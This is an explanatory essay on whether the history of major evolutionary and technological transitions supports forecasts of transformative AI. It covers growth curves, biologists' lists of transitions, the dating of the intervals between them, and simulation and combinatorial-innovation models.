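# Do past evolutionary and technological transitions help forecast transformative AI?

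## The argument from past transitions to future AI

Life and technology have passed through several transitions, which are lasting changes that make new kinds of organisms, societies or technologies possible. Many of these transitions used earlier ones as parts or preconditions, a pattern of cumulative innovation. Animals are made of cooperating cells, so cells had to come first. Language arose among animals with large brains. Writing gave language a permanent form, and science, which needs a record of earlier findings, developed among people who could write. Physicists, mathematicians and engineers later built electronic computers. Present-day artificial intelligence (AI) runs on those computers and learns largely from what people have written.

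Some writers infer that the chain has at least one more link, a leap as large as the greatest of the past, with AI as its cause. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea popular, and others have come to it through biology, economics or the theory of control systems. Their versions differ a good deal, but most fit this outline:

1. The history of life and technology falls into stages.
2. Later stages needed earlier ones.
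3. Successive stages come faster, or bring larger gains, than the stages before them.
4. Whatever caused this pattern still operates.
5. AI is the next stage.

A critic can reject any one of these premises and keep the rest. The number of stages in premise 1 depends on how large a change has to be to count. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists five technological transformations since 1770, from steam power to the internet, but calls only the agricultural and industrial revolutions "production revolutions". Someone who suspects that historians draw these boundaries arbitrarily can still agree that railways needed steam engines and that growth has sped up. A critic of premise 2 might credit farming more to a steadier climate after the last ice age than to any earlier invention, and accept the other premises. Premise 3 is a separate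 claim, because each stage could build on the last without the stages arriving any faster. Someone could also accept that growth has sped up for ten thousand years, attribute this to rising population, and doubt premise 4 because population may stop rising. And someone who accepts the first four premises may expect the next stage to come from biotechnology, or from something nobody has named yet.

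Premise 2 is the easiest to illustrate, but it supports less than the illustrations suggest. The fact that one stage was necessary for the next doesn't show that the next was likely, let alone that it was due. Writing needed language, for example, but most of the languages that people have spoken never had a script of their own.

### Four forecasts in one

The argument's conclusion combines four forecasts that need different evidence: that another leap will come, when it will come, how large it will be, and that AI will cause it. Premises 1, 2 and 4 bear mostly on whether a leap will come at all. Any date, and most estimates of size, must come from premise 3. Premise 5 needs evidence about AI, because facts about cells or steam engines can't establish it.

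Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, separated the historical argument from the probability estimate better than most. Writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he pointed to two epochal events in roughly the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and concluded that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. He also put the probability of such a change through AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He based that estimate mainly on long discussions with a few AI researchers about recent progress and the remaining technical problems, not on history. Two events in 10,000 years, naively treated as a constant rate, give about 0.4% for any 20-year window. The rest of his estimate must come from beliefs about AI or from an assumption that history is speeding up.

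Karnofsky's term "transformative AI", which is still in use, means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He also gave some more concrete tests, and meeting any one of them would probably be enough. One is whether AI can do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. Another is whether AI could fill every role of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives a transition of this size.

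The bar for calling AI transformative is higher than it sounds, and Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Electricity would probably not qualify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone grant that electricity and the internal combustion engine transformed many parts of life, but argue that neither alone changed the nature of civilisation as farming did, or changed measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution. They hold that all transformative changes, large and small, share what they call practical irreversibility, meaning that no group could undo the change, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. By that standard, nuclear weapons transformed war but not everything else.

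Superintelligence is a different idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Their description is more demanding because it compares AI with every laboratory, company and government combined, while Bostrom's might only require comparing it with individual people.

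AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform society while remaining worse than people at much else. The distinction also affects which historical precedents apply. Farming and industry are precedents for a change in society of a certain size, but not for superintelligence, because neither involved the appearance of a new and much more capable kind of mind. The only precedent for that is the evolution of the human brain.

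### Three ways of growing

Claims about when a transition will happen and how large it will be usually rest on a growth curve, and three kinds matter here. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth speeds up, then slows and levels off as it approaches a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

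Suppose three quantities start at 100 and initially grow by about 1% a year. The exponential one keeps growing at that rate forever. The hyperbolic one has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size, so it grows by 2% a year at 200 and 10% at 1,000. The logistic one has a ceiling of 400, and its growth rate falls as it approaches that ceiling, to about 0.67% at 200 and 0.33% at 300.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
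|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 20 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
| 50 | 165 | 200 | 157 |
| 90 | 246 | 1,000 | 210 |
| 99 | 269 | 10,000 | 222 |
| 200 | 739 | no value | 331 |

The two curves are nearly the same for the first twenty years, and estimates made from old bones or tax rolls are too imprecise to distinguish 121 from 125. Yet their later forecasts are very different. On the hyperbolic curve, nearly all the growth comes in the decade before year 100, the singularity date, when the formula gives infinity. The exponential curve has no such date. A real population or economy cannot be infinite, so the singularity date is a property of the curve, and something must break the trend before then.

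The logistic curve poses a problem for premise 3 because its yearly gains grow until about year 82, when it passes half its ceiling, and then shrink. An observer in year 50 could correctly report that growth was accelerating, even though it would start to slow about three decades later. Acceleration so far is therefore weak evidence about what comes next, unless there is independent reason to think the ceiling is far away.

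### A cause that could still be at work

Such a reason has to come from a cause, not from a curve alone. Premise 4 concerns that cause, and writers have proposed several candidates.

An early candidate came from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Valentin Turchin's term "metasystem transition" describes any case where copies of a system become parts of a larger one that also contains a mechanism for controlling them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition* gives the joining of single cells into multicellular bodies as the classic example. It also includes the computer, where a stored program controls the arithmetic that was the top level of a mechanical calculator. In *From Step to Step*, a chapter of his book *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin compared the result to a child on a giant staircase who cannot climb at all for years but, once able to climb one step,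 can climb them all. Likewise, people who have learned to make a tool can make a tool for making tools, and so on up to modern industry. He expected automation and computers to change production more than the first industrial revolution had.

Turchin called the metasystem transition the "universal quantum of development". He proposed to assume that any qualitative change, at any level of a system, comes from a metasystem transition somewhere inside it. Anyone who assumes this will find a series of such transitions in history, whatever happened. The biologists' list of major transitions uses narrower criteria.

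AI's special place in the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (also cited as Good 1966). In a passage reprinted in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His reasoning does not rely on history, and would be equally strong or weak if there had been no transitions between bacteria and computers. It is also in tension with premise 4, because a machine that designs its successors would be a new cause of change, and the pace of change under the old causes would then be a poor guide to the pace under the new one. Measurement is needed to determine whether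 AI research already feeds back on itself in this way.

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, offers a recent version of the argument that tries to connect its historical and technological halves through one mechanism, reuse. He draws on evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how embryos develop and how this affects evolution. Very distantly related organisms share what he calls conserved core processes, such as the genes that lay out an animal's body, the internal scaffolding of cells and the basic pathways of metabolism. These processes evolved early. On this view, most of the large changes since then altered regulation, meaning where, when and how strongly an organism uses genes it already has.

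In a well-known fruit fly experiment, switching on a gene called *Eyeless* in the wrong place produced eye-like structures on the wings. These had light-sensing cells but lacked the nerve connections needed to see. A small change had reused the existing programme for building an eye. Small changes can also alter limbs, because muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow in response to signals from the tissues around them. A mutation that lengthens a bone can therefore produce a working longer limb without separate mutations for the muscles, nerves and blood vessels.

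Erden infers from this that the larger a lineage's stock of working processes, the less it has to change to produce something new, and the faster its capability can rise. He holds that the same is true of technology, where inventors recombine existing inventions, the new devices help produce knowledge, and the knowledge leads to further devices. On this view, an AI-driven singularity, which he defines loosely as a period when major breakthroughs arrive so fast that the human condition changes within a lifetime, would continue a process that began with life.

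The mechanism explains well how a big change can take little to produce, but it is much weaker evidence that change has sped up. Erden's landmarks are the first life 3.5–4 billion years ago, complex cells at 2–2.5 billion, multicellular organisms at about 1 billion, vertebrates at 500 million and the genus *Homo* at 3 million. Taking midpoints, the gaps are about 1.5, 1.25, 0.5 and 0.5 billion years. He calls them comparable, "even somewhat shortening". The case for acceleration therefore depends mainly on the other half of premise 3, larger gains, but he only describes the leaps in complexity and gives no scale for measuring them. He notes that he uses "exponential" only conceptually, for any process that keeps accelerating through recursive improvement, and he leaves aside whether growth eventually saturates. As a result, his account gives no basis for choosing between the columns of the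 table above. It gives some reason to expect further leaps, but not by any particular date.

Reuse can also hold back progress, because an old component becomes harder to replace as more parts depend on it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the QWERTY keyboard, patented for typewriters in 1878 and still dominant nearly 140 years later. The same logic applies to a metabolic pathway or an operating system. The fact that components are reused doesn't show whether reuse helps or hinders progress overall.

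On premise 5, Erden argues that current machine learning lacks what the next stage requires. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, stores what it learns in a vast number of adjustable values, and training it on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned before. Language models can adapt to examples within a conversation, but he does not count this as learning because the stored values stay the same. He also thinks present systems cannot reuse learned skills as building blocks for new ones, the ability he credits with driving acceleration. He proposes a new design, with protected modules and a higher level that regulates their use, and thinks it could make a singularity a tangible prospect in the near future. He therefore accepts the first four premises but applies the fifth to a kind of AI that, by his account, exists only in early demonstrations.

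This requirement may be too strict. By Erden's own account, technology has accelerated since at least the industrial revolution, even though human experts die and each new generation has to train from scratch, which is a worse limitation than overwriting. Erden counts freedom from this limitation as an advantage AI would have over people. Technology still accumulated because books, instruments and machines preserved the results. AI systems that leave behind working software, proofs or experimental data add to the same store, whether or not any single network remembers producing them. If reuse drives acceleration, it is not obvious that the reuse has to happen inside the machine.

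## Comparative biology and the list of major transitions

Turchin and Erden defined their stages broadly enough for the sequence to run from cells to computers. Evolutionary biologists have a stricter list, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 1995 in a book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and a companion article, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995). In the article, they argued that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex, and that the evidence does not show a general trend in that direction. Some lineages plainly did grow more complex, since a horse is more complex than a bacterium. They suggested that this happened through a few major transitions, which changed how organisms store and transmit hereditary information. In many of these transitions, they noticed, things that had once reproduced separately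 came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

Their list has eight entries. A prokaryote is a cell without a nucleus, such as a bacterium, and a eukaryote is an organism whose cells have one. RNA is a chemical relative of DNA that can both carry information and speed up reactions.

| Transition | Approximate date (years ago) | What changed | Earlier transition required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to molecules in compartments | Before 3.5 billion | Molecules in one compartment shared a fate | None |
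| Separate genes to chromosomes | Before 3.5 billion | Linked genes replicated together | Compartments |
| RNA as gene and enzyme to DNA genes and protein enzymes | Before 3.5 billion | Different molecules stored information and did chemical work | Probably chromosomes |
| Prokaryotes to eukaryotes | By 1.65 billion | One cell came to live and reproduce inside another | Genetic code |
| Asexual clones to sexual populations | By 1.05 billion | Offspring combined genes from two parents | Arose with eukaryotes |
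| Single cells to animals, plants and fungi | By 1.05 billion (algae), 550 million (animals) | Cells reproduced as parts of a body | Eukaryotes |
| Solitary animals to colonies with sterile castes | Perhaps 150 million (termites) | Some members raised others' young instead of their own | Animals |
| Primate societies to human societies with language | Perhaps 2 million to 100,000 | People could pass on an unlimited range of messages | Animals, but not insect colonies |

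Molecules left no fossils, so the first three entries have no separate dates. The dates for eukaryotes are minimum ages from *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025), which disputes the idea that human evolution depended on a few extremely improbable steps. Fossils with eukaryotic features go back about 1.65 billion years, but the oldest that clearly descend from the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes are about 1.05 billion years old. Erden's date for complex cells, 2–2.5 billion years ago, is earlier than either. The dates for termites and language are rougher still, and those for language range from early *Homo erectus* to early *Homo sapiens*.

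### How two cells became one individual

The eukaryotic cell is the clearest case of separate organisms becoming one. Its ancestors were probably a bacterium and an archaeon, a single-celled organism from a different branch of life. Both could live and reproduce alone. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy.

Biologists disagree about how the bacterium got inside. The host may already have been able to engulf other cells and failed to digest one, or the partnership may have come first and supplied the energy that engulfing needed. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, found the question more obscure than it had seemed twenty years earlier. He also argued that mitochondria probably made very large genomes possible by giving the cell more energy for each gene, but that this doesn't show that the first eukaryotic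 features needed mitochondria. The size ranges of prokaryotic and eukaryotic genomes overlap at around 10,000 genes, so a prokaryote might have had enough genes to evolve those features without mitochondria.

Bacteria that live inside another cell do not automatically form a new individual with it. If some of them divide faster than the rest, they will take over the population inside their host, even if this starves the host. Szathmáry's "stochastic corrector" model shows how selection between hosts can counter this. When a host divides, its daughters receive different mixtures of bacteria by chance. Daughters with a workable balance grow and divide sooner, so they leave more descendants. When each host contains few bacteria, has a single parent and takes in no bacteria from its neighbours, this selection works best and a bacterium can do well only if its host does.

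Selection then favours symbionts that divide in step with the host. Over time, many mitochondrial genes moved to the nucleus. Once the nucleus has a working copy of a gene, and the cell can deliver its protein to the mitochondrion, losing the original copy does little harm. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes and rely on the nucleus for most of their proteins. A mitochondrion that escaped would therefore die, and most eukaryotic cells would die without their mitochondria. Reversing this dependence would require one partner to regain many lost genes while the other evolved to live without it, and most of the intermediate steps would bring no benefit.

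Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this contingent irreversibility. The dependence is a product of history, and neither partner had to gain from the dependence itself. Some eukaryotes have since reduced their mitochondria to remnants, but this did not restore the bacterium's independence. Irreversibility explains why a transition lasts, but it doesn't make another one likely.

### Changes in information and changes in individuality

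Szathmáry's 2015 revision cut the list to seven. He merged compartments and chromosomes into one transition, the origin of protocells, and made sex part of the origin of eukaryotes. Two parents must cooperate to produce offspring, but a mating pair does not produce new mating pairs or become a component of anything larger. He added plastids, the structures in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. They originated long after the first eukaryotes, when a eukaryote took in a photosynthetic bacterium, much as mitochondria had originated from an earlier bacterium. Other eukaryotes later acquired plastids by taking in whole algae.

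The revised list still combines changes in information with changes in individuality. Szathmáry defended this as "a feature rather than a bug", arguing that anything that evolves must both multiply and pass on its variations. The two kinds of change can also depend on each other. In a body with specialised cells, liver cells must produce more liver cells, although every cell has essentially the same DNA. This requires a further system of inheritance that controls which genes a cell uses.

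In *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) would count only changes in individuality as major transitions, though he grants that they often accompany changes in "the way information is transmitted". He thinks the idea of a change in information transmission is too murky to settle what belongs on the list, and that biologists are more likely to find a general theory if the events have something definite in common. His definition removes the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, sex and language from the list.

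*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets out two tests for whether a group has become a new individual. Its members must be unable to reproduce outside the group, and they must have so little conflict that the group behaves as if it had a single interest. Social aphids have little conflict but fail the first test, because a queen can still breed without her soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another but have too much conflict to pass the second. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants pass both tests, and West and colleagues judge that humans pass neither.

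Language easily qualifies as a change in how information is passed on. Most animals that learn signals from one another can pass on only a few types, but people can form far more sentences than there have ever been speakers. Language also let culture accumulate without any obvious limit. It is much less clear that language created a new kind of individual. A person can leave one society, join another and have children there, whereas a muscle cell can't leave the body and reproduce elsewhere.

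Szathmáry accepts that human groups are too short-lived for a transition in the purely biological sense, but argues that language societies share important features with the other cases. Unrelated people cooperate on a large scale and negotiate who does which job. Grandmothers, who no longer reproduce, help raise their relatives' children. Groups with different customs also compete, and successful customs spread. These are good reasons to think human society is unusual, but none makes people unable to reproduce outside a particular group.

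Researchers still disagree about whether and when humans went through a transition in individuality. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of papers in which some contributors date the transition to more than 500,000 years ago and others to the start of farming. In the same collection, the biologist Daniel McShea argues that no such transition has happened or is likely to happen soon. Carmel and colleagues, who include Szathmáry, call the field largely speculative.

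The definition of a major transition affects the argument about AI because language connects the biological stages to farming, writing and industry. If only transitions that produce new kinds of individuals count, language drops off the 1995 list and the most recent entry is the insect colony. The biological sequence then ends on a branch that didn't lead to people, so one cannot simply extend it through human history.

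### Counting new ways of living instead

In *Directionality in the history of life* (2000), the palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach used a different criterion to identify six "megatrajectories", each of which added new ways for organisms to obtain resources and occupy environments. The six are the path from the origin of life to the last common ancestor of living things, the diversification of prokaryotes, single-celled eukaryotes, multicellular life, life on land, and intelligence with technology.

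Knoll and Bambach's list has no separate entries for chromosomes, sex or insect colonies. It does include life on land, although that required neither a new kind of individual nor a new system of inheritance. Forests gave animals new sources of food and shelter, which is enough to meet the list's criterion. Technology qualifies for a similar reason, so Knoll and Bambach can include humans without deciding whether a society is an individual.

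Other biologists have drawn up different lists. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the 1995 list with Nick Lane's ten great inventions, which include sight, warm blood and death, and with a list of six by Eugene Koonin that starts with protein folds and ends with the main groups of animals. The eukaryotic cell is the only entry named on all three of these lists and on Knoll and Bambach's. Koonin's list has no human entry. So the number of stages in premise 1 of the argument, and whether humans are among them, depend on what a biologist wants the list to explain.

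### Dependence without a general upward trend

Premise 2, that later stages needed earlier ones, holds for some pairs. Eukaryotes could not have formed from two prokaryotes before prokaryotes existed. The case for chromosomes is also good, though less obvious. Models that Szathmáry cites suggest that efficient, specialised enzymes could evolve only after chromosomes had linked genes together. Before then, a dividing protocell could easily leave one of its daughters without an essential gene. Enzymes that each did several jobs badly reduced this danger because the cell needed fewer genes.

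Other pairs have no such connection, so the list is better understood as a branching tree than as a sequence in which each transition required the one before. Human language did not require termite colonies, for example. Multicellularity did not always require eukaryotes either, since West and colleagues count some cyanobacteria, which are prokaryotes, among the organisms that became obligately multicellular. The complex multicellularity of animals, plants and fungi does seem to have required the eukaryotic cell.

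Most lineages never went through further major transitions. Prokaryotes remain the most abundant organisms on Earth, and Okasha points out that the great majority of their lineages have kept something close to their ancient form. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, adds that after a transition, complex organisms live alongside simpler ones rather than replacing them.

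The most complex organisms may have become more complex because life began near the minimum possible complexity, so early lineages could not become much simpler. If each lineage changes at random, some will become more complex, and both average and maximum complexity will rise even though no lineage tends to become more complex. Biologists call this diffusion from a wall. Knoll and Bambach think that it is only part of the explanation, and that evolution within some groups was directional. They also argue that their six stages follow a logical order that life elsewhere might share. Even if they are right, the order does not determine how long each stage lasts, and a planet could remain at one stage until its star made it uninhabitable.

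Knowing what pushes a population into a transition would help, but the causes were often much less dramatic than the results. *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, which applies the approach to minds, gives chromosomes as an example. Selection may have favoured them because they reduced conflict between genes, and they made complex gene networks possible only later. Biologists put chromosomes on the list because of these large consequences, which played no part in causing chromosomes to evolve.

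Szathmáry accepts that his theory explains more than it predicts, but he offers one test that could apply in advance. If organisms that used to reproduce separately join together, benefit from each other's abilities and begin to inherit in a new way, he thinks the population is heading for a transition. Okasha is more cautious, because partial cooperation may be stable and go no further. Even Szathmáry thinks that only later evolution can show whether a transition was major or one of the "limited transitions" that produced a new unit but no great variety of descendants.

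The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how hard it is to predict what a transition will lead to. Its ancestor acquired a photosynthetic bacterium independently of plants, about 60 million years ago according to Szathmáry and 90–140 million according to Mills and colleagues. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, while the earlier acquisition led to all land plants. An observer who saw both events begin would have had little reason to expect such different results. A forecast based on Szathmáry's signs would also require knowing what share of the populations that show them complete the change, and how long they take. He gives neither figure, so his theory provides no rate for the next transition.

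### Do the intervals get shorter?

The dates give some support to the claim that transitions arrive faster and faster, but only for certain choices of event. These are the gaps between successive events, starting from cells 3.5 billion years ago. The last row uses the datable megatrajectories and dates land plants to about 470 million years ago.

| Events after the first cells | Successive gaps (billions of years) |
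|---|---|
| Eukaryotes, animals, termites, humans | 1.85, 1.1, 0.4, 0.15 |
| Eukaryotes, multicellular algae, termites, humans | 1.85, 0.6, 0.9, 0.15 |
| Eukaryotes, animals, land plants, humans | 1.85, 1.1, 0.08, 0.47 |

In the first row, every gap is shorter than the one before. The second row replaces animals with *Bangiomorpha*, a multicellular red alga that lived about 1.05 billion years ago, and the gaps no longer shorten steadily. The 1995 entry covers plants as well as animals, so the only strong reason to use the date for animals is that people are descended from them. Mills and colleagues examined another sequence leading to humans, one that includes photosynthesis but not insect colonies. Its gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest.

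Without humans, the first row has only three shrinking gaps, which is little evidence for a trend, followed by 150 million years with no new entry. The third row would end with land plants. Life would then have gone 470 million years without a new stage, after one that took only 80 million years, which looks more like a slowdown than an acceleration.

The fossil record may also exaggerate any acceleration. Mills and colleagues argue that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed its independent origin of photosynthesis. Small innovations like this are much harder to detect when they are old, so the distant past appears to have had fewer of them than it did.

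Each gap in the first row is between about 0.36 and 0.6 times as long as the previous one. Even if this pattern is real, it puts the next transition roughly 55 to 90 million years after language. The predicted wait falls to centuries or decades only if the list also includes farming, writing and industry, which all happened within a single species. Listing the earlier history of life in the same detail would add eyes, flight, flowers and many other developments, which would fill many of the long gaps that make the recent ones look short.

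## Simulations, experiments and archaeology of cumulative innovation

The fossil record shows the order of the major transitions, but not why later ones needed earlier ones or whether building on earlier stages makes new transitions arrive faster. Models and experiments are better suited to both questions because researchers can remove a stage and run the process again.

### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers often phone them, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

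Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 43 in a million. He therefore needs about 23,000 attempts per watch. An average attempt lasts about 100 parts, so he handles roughly 2.3 million parts for each watch he finishes.

Hora must complete 111 units per watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but he finishes each one on the first try about 90% of the time. Allowing for failures, he adds about 10.6 pieces per completed unit, or about 1,170 per watch, which makes him about 2,000 times as fast as Tempus. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000, mainly because he assumed Hora adds only five pieces per attempt, when most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten.

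Simon warned readers not to take the number seriously when thinking about evolution, and it is very sensitive to the chance of a call. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast as Tempus. Stable intermediate stages can matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on how fragile unfinished work is.

The parable gives a good reason to expect complex things to contain simpler things that can survive alone, but no reason to expect acceleration. Simon argued that if units at every level have about the same number of components, each level should take about the same time to assemble. He suggested, more as an illustration than as a literal estimate, that multicellular organisms might take about as long to evolve from single cells as single cells took from large molecules. If each level is ten times as large as the one below and takes the same time to assemble, size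 grows exponentially rather than hyperbolically.

Simon's essay has a second example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries settings blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever one dial is right, he will need only about 500, because he can recognise partial solutions and keep them. Evolution has no one to recognise partial solutions, so natural selection will keep one only if it is already useful.

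### Removing the stepping stones

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this condition with Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for the energy they need to run. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could only reproduce. A program could multiply its energy supply by evolving any of nine logical functions, with larger rewards for harder functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they match.

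The researchers let populations evolve for about 16,000 generations under different rewards:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU even though they tested more programs, on average about 21 million different ones, compared with 12 million in the populations with every reward. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU could be built.

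Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step through a single mutation, but it relied on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The mutation just before it had cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on a mutation that was harmful when it occurred.

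No particular simpler function was essential, since each of the eight was missing from the immediate parent of at least one program that first performed EQU. This supports a loose version of premise 2 from the first section, that later stages need some earlier stages but could have used different ones.

The experimenters chose a function that could evolve from simpler, useful ones, and a sceptic might object that this biased the experiment towards success. Lenski and colleagues reply that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. Their reply is fair, but it leaves open how often intermediate steps are rewarded this conveniently in nature or technology. Even with every reward in place, more than half of the populations never evolved EQU.

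*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) reports a stricter result from a similar experiment on technology. The simulation began with one elementary logic gate and a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. At each step, it wired together between 2 and 12 existing components at random. If the new circuit came closer to meeting a need than existing ones did, or did the same job with fewer components, the simulation kept it as a component for later inventions.

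With a list of needs chosen to lead towards addition, the system produced a circuit for adding two 8-digit binary numbers within 64,000 steps. Blind search would almost certainly have failed, because a circuit with that many inputs and outputs can behave in more than 10^177,554 different ways. But when Arthur and Polak deleted one intermediate need, the "full adder", which adds two digits and a carried digit, the system did not produce even a 2-digit adder in a million steps. When they tried needs with no regular pattern, the system often could not meet them by building on the usual intermediate circuits.

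The circuits are also relevant to acceleration, because few needs were met early on and then solutions arrived in clusters. For example, once the system had a circuit for the logical operation OR, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. This resembles the burst of inventions that followed the transistor. But a burst after a key invention is different from a lasting increase in the rate of invention, and a model with a fixed list of needs must eventually run out of things to invent.

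Avida's programs could reproduce from the start, whereas *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), by Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. The researchers paired the programs and ran each pair's code together. A program could reproduce only if its own instructions happened to copy it over its partner. The researchers also divided the programs among 32 niches, each with a different formula to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of being paired but did nothing to copy it.

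Self-copying programs emerged from the random code anyway. The first successful kind used all 32 bytes for copying, and as it spread, the number of formulas solved fell. It was later replaced by a kind that needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for calculation, and the number of formulas solved rose. This resembles the major transitions biologists describe, because a change in how programs passed on information made new abilities possible. It also shows that a successful stage can temporarily set other abilities back.

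The harder formulas depended on stepping stones from other niches. When the niches were completely isolated, programs solved only straight-line formulas. They did best when 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, and worse when 50% did. Cicala and colleagues also devoted populations 32 times as large as a niche to single formulas, but those populations solved at most the 15 easiest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

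A training sequence that retraced the ancestry of successful programs worked markedly better on the harder formulas than one ordered from easy to hard. Someone who ranks stages by complexity may therefore misjudge which stage leads to which. There was also a limit to what the system could achieve, partly because each program was only 32 bytes long.

### When every invention is an ingredient

The needs in these experiments came from fixed lists. Economists and biologists have built models without such a list, in which every new thing can become an ingredient of later ones. *Recombinant growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station that creates new plant varieties by crossing old ones. Ten varieties can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so a tenfold increase in varieties gives 110 times as many possible crosses.

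The "theory of the adjacent possible", which the biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed, extends this idea to combinations of any size. The adjacent possible is the set of things that are one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write the number of items at the next step as

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) × M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of items now, and μ is the share of them lost at each step. C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of those items, and αᵢ is the share of these combinations that produce something new. Σ means adding up the results for pairs, triples and so on.

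Suppose there are two items at first, no item is ever lost and every combination produces a new item. Two items form one pair, bringing the total to three. Three items form three pairs and one triple, bringing the total to seven. Seven items form 120 combinations, bringing the total to 127. The next total is about 10^38, and the one after that far exceeds the number of particles in the observable universe.

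This example explodes at once because every combination works. A long plateau appears when few do. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version in which chance decides when new items appear. In their worked example, there are 10 items at first. In each unit of time, every item has about a 1% chance of inspiring a new one by itself, every pair a 0.01% chance, every triple a 0.0001% chance, and so on. Their formula implies these averages:

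| Number of items | Time taken to reach it | Wait for the next item |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 67 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 195 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 227 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 241.0 | 0.007 |
| Infinity | 241.7 | None |

Going from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 units of time, and going from 100 to infinity takes only another 47.

The sudden rise comes from the assumption that each combination has a fixed chance of success per unit of time, however many other combinations there are. If new items arose only from single items, growth would stay at 1% and the curve would be exponential. If pairs can also produce new items, the number of opportunities rises roughly with the square of the number of items. That is enough to cause an explosion, though larger combinations make it faster. When Steel and colleagues simulated the example with combinations of at most four items, the average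 time to reach 5,000 items was about 250.

But someone has to test the combinations. A hundred items form 161,700 triples, and a thousand form about 166 million. The model in effect assumes that testing effort rises with the number of combinations. If instead 1,000 inventors each test one combination a year and 1 in 100 works, they will produce ten new items a year whether a million or a trillion combinations remain untested, so the number of items will grow linearly. If inventors try the most promising combinations first and good ideas become harder to find, that rate will fall.

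The main theme of Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* is that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not by their ability to generate them. In his model, possible combinations become so plentiful that their number stops affecting the growth rate. Cortês and colleagues also suggest that a shortage of inventors might moderate the explosion, but they leave modelling this for future work. Recombination can therefore explain acceleration only if something keeps increasing the capacity to test ideas, such as a growing population or machines that do research.

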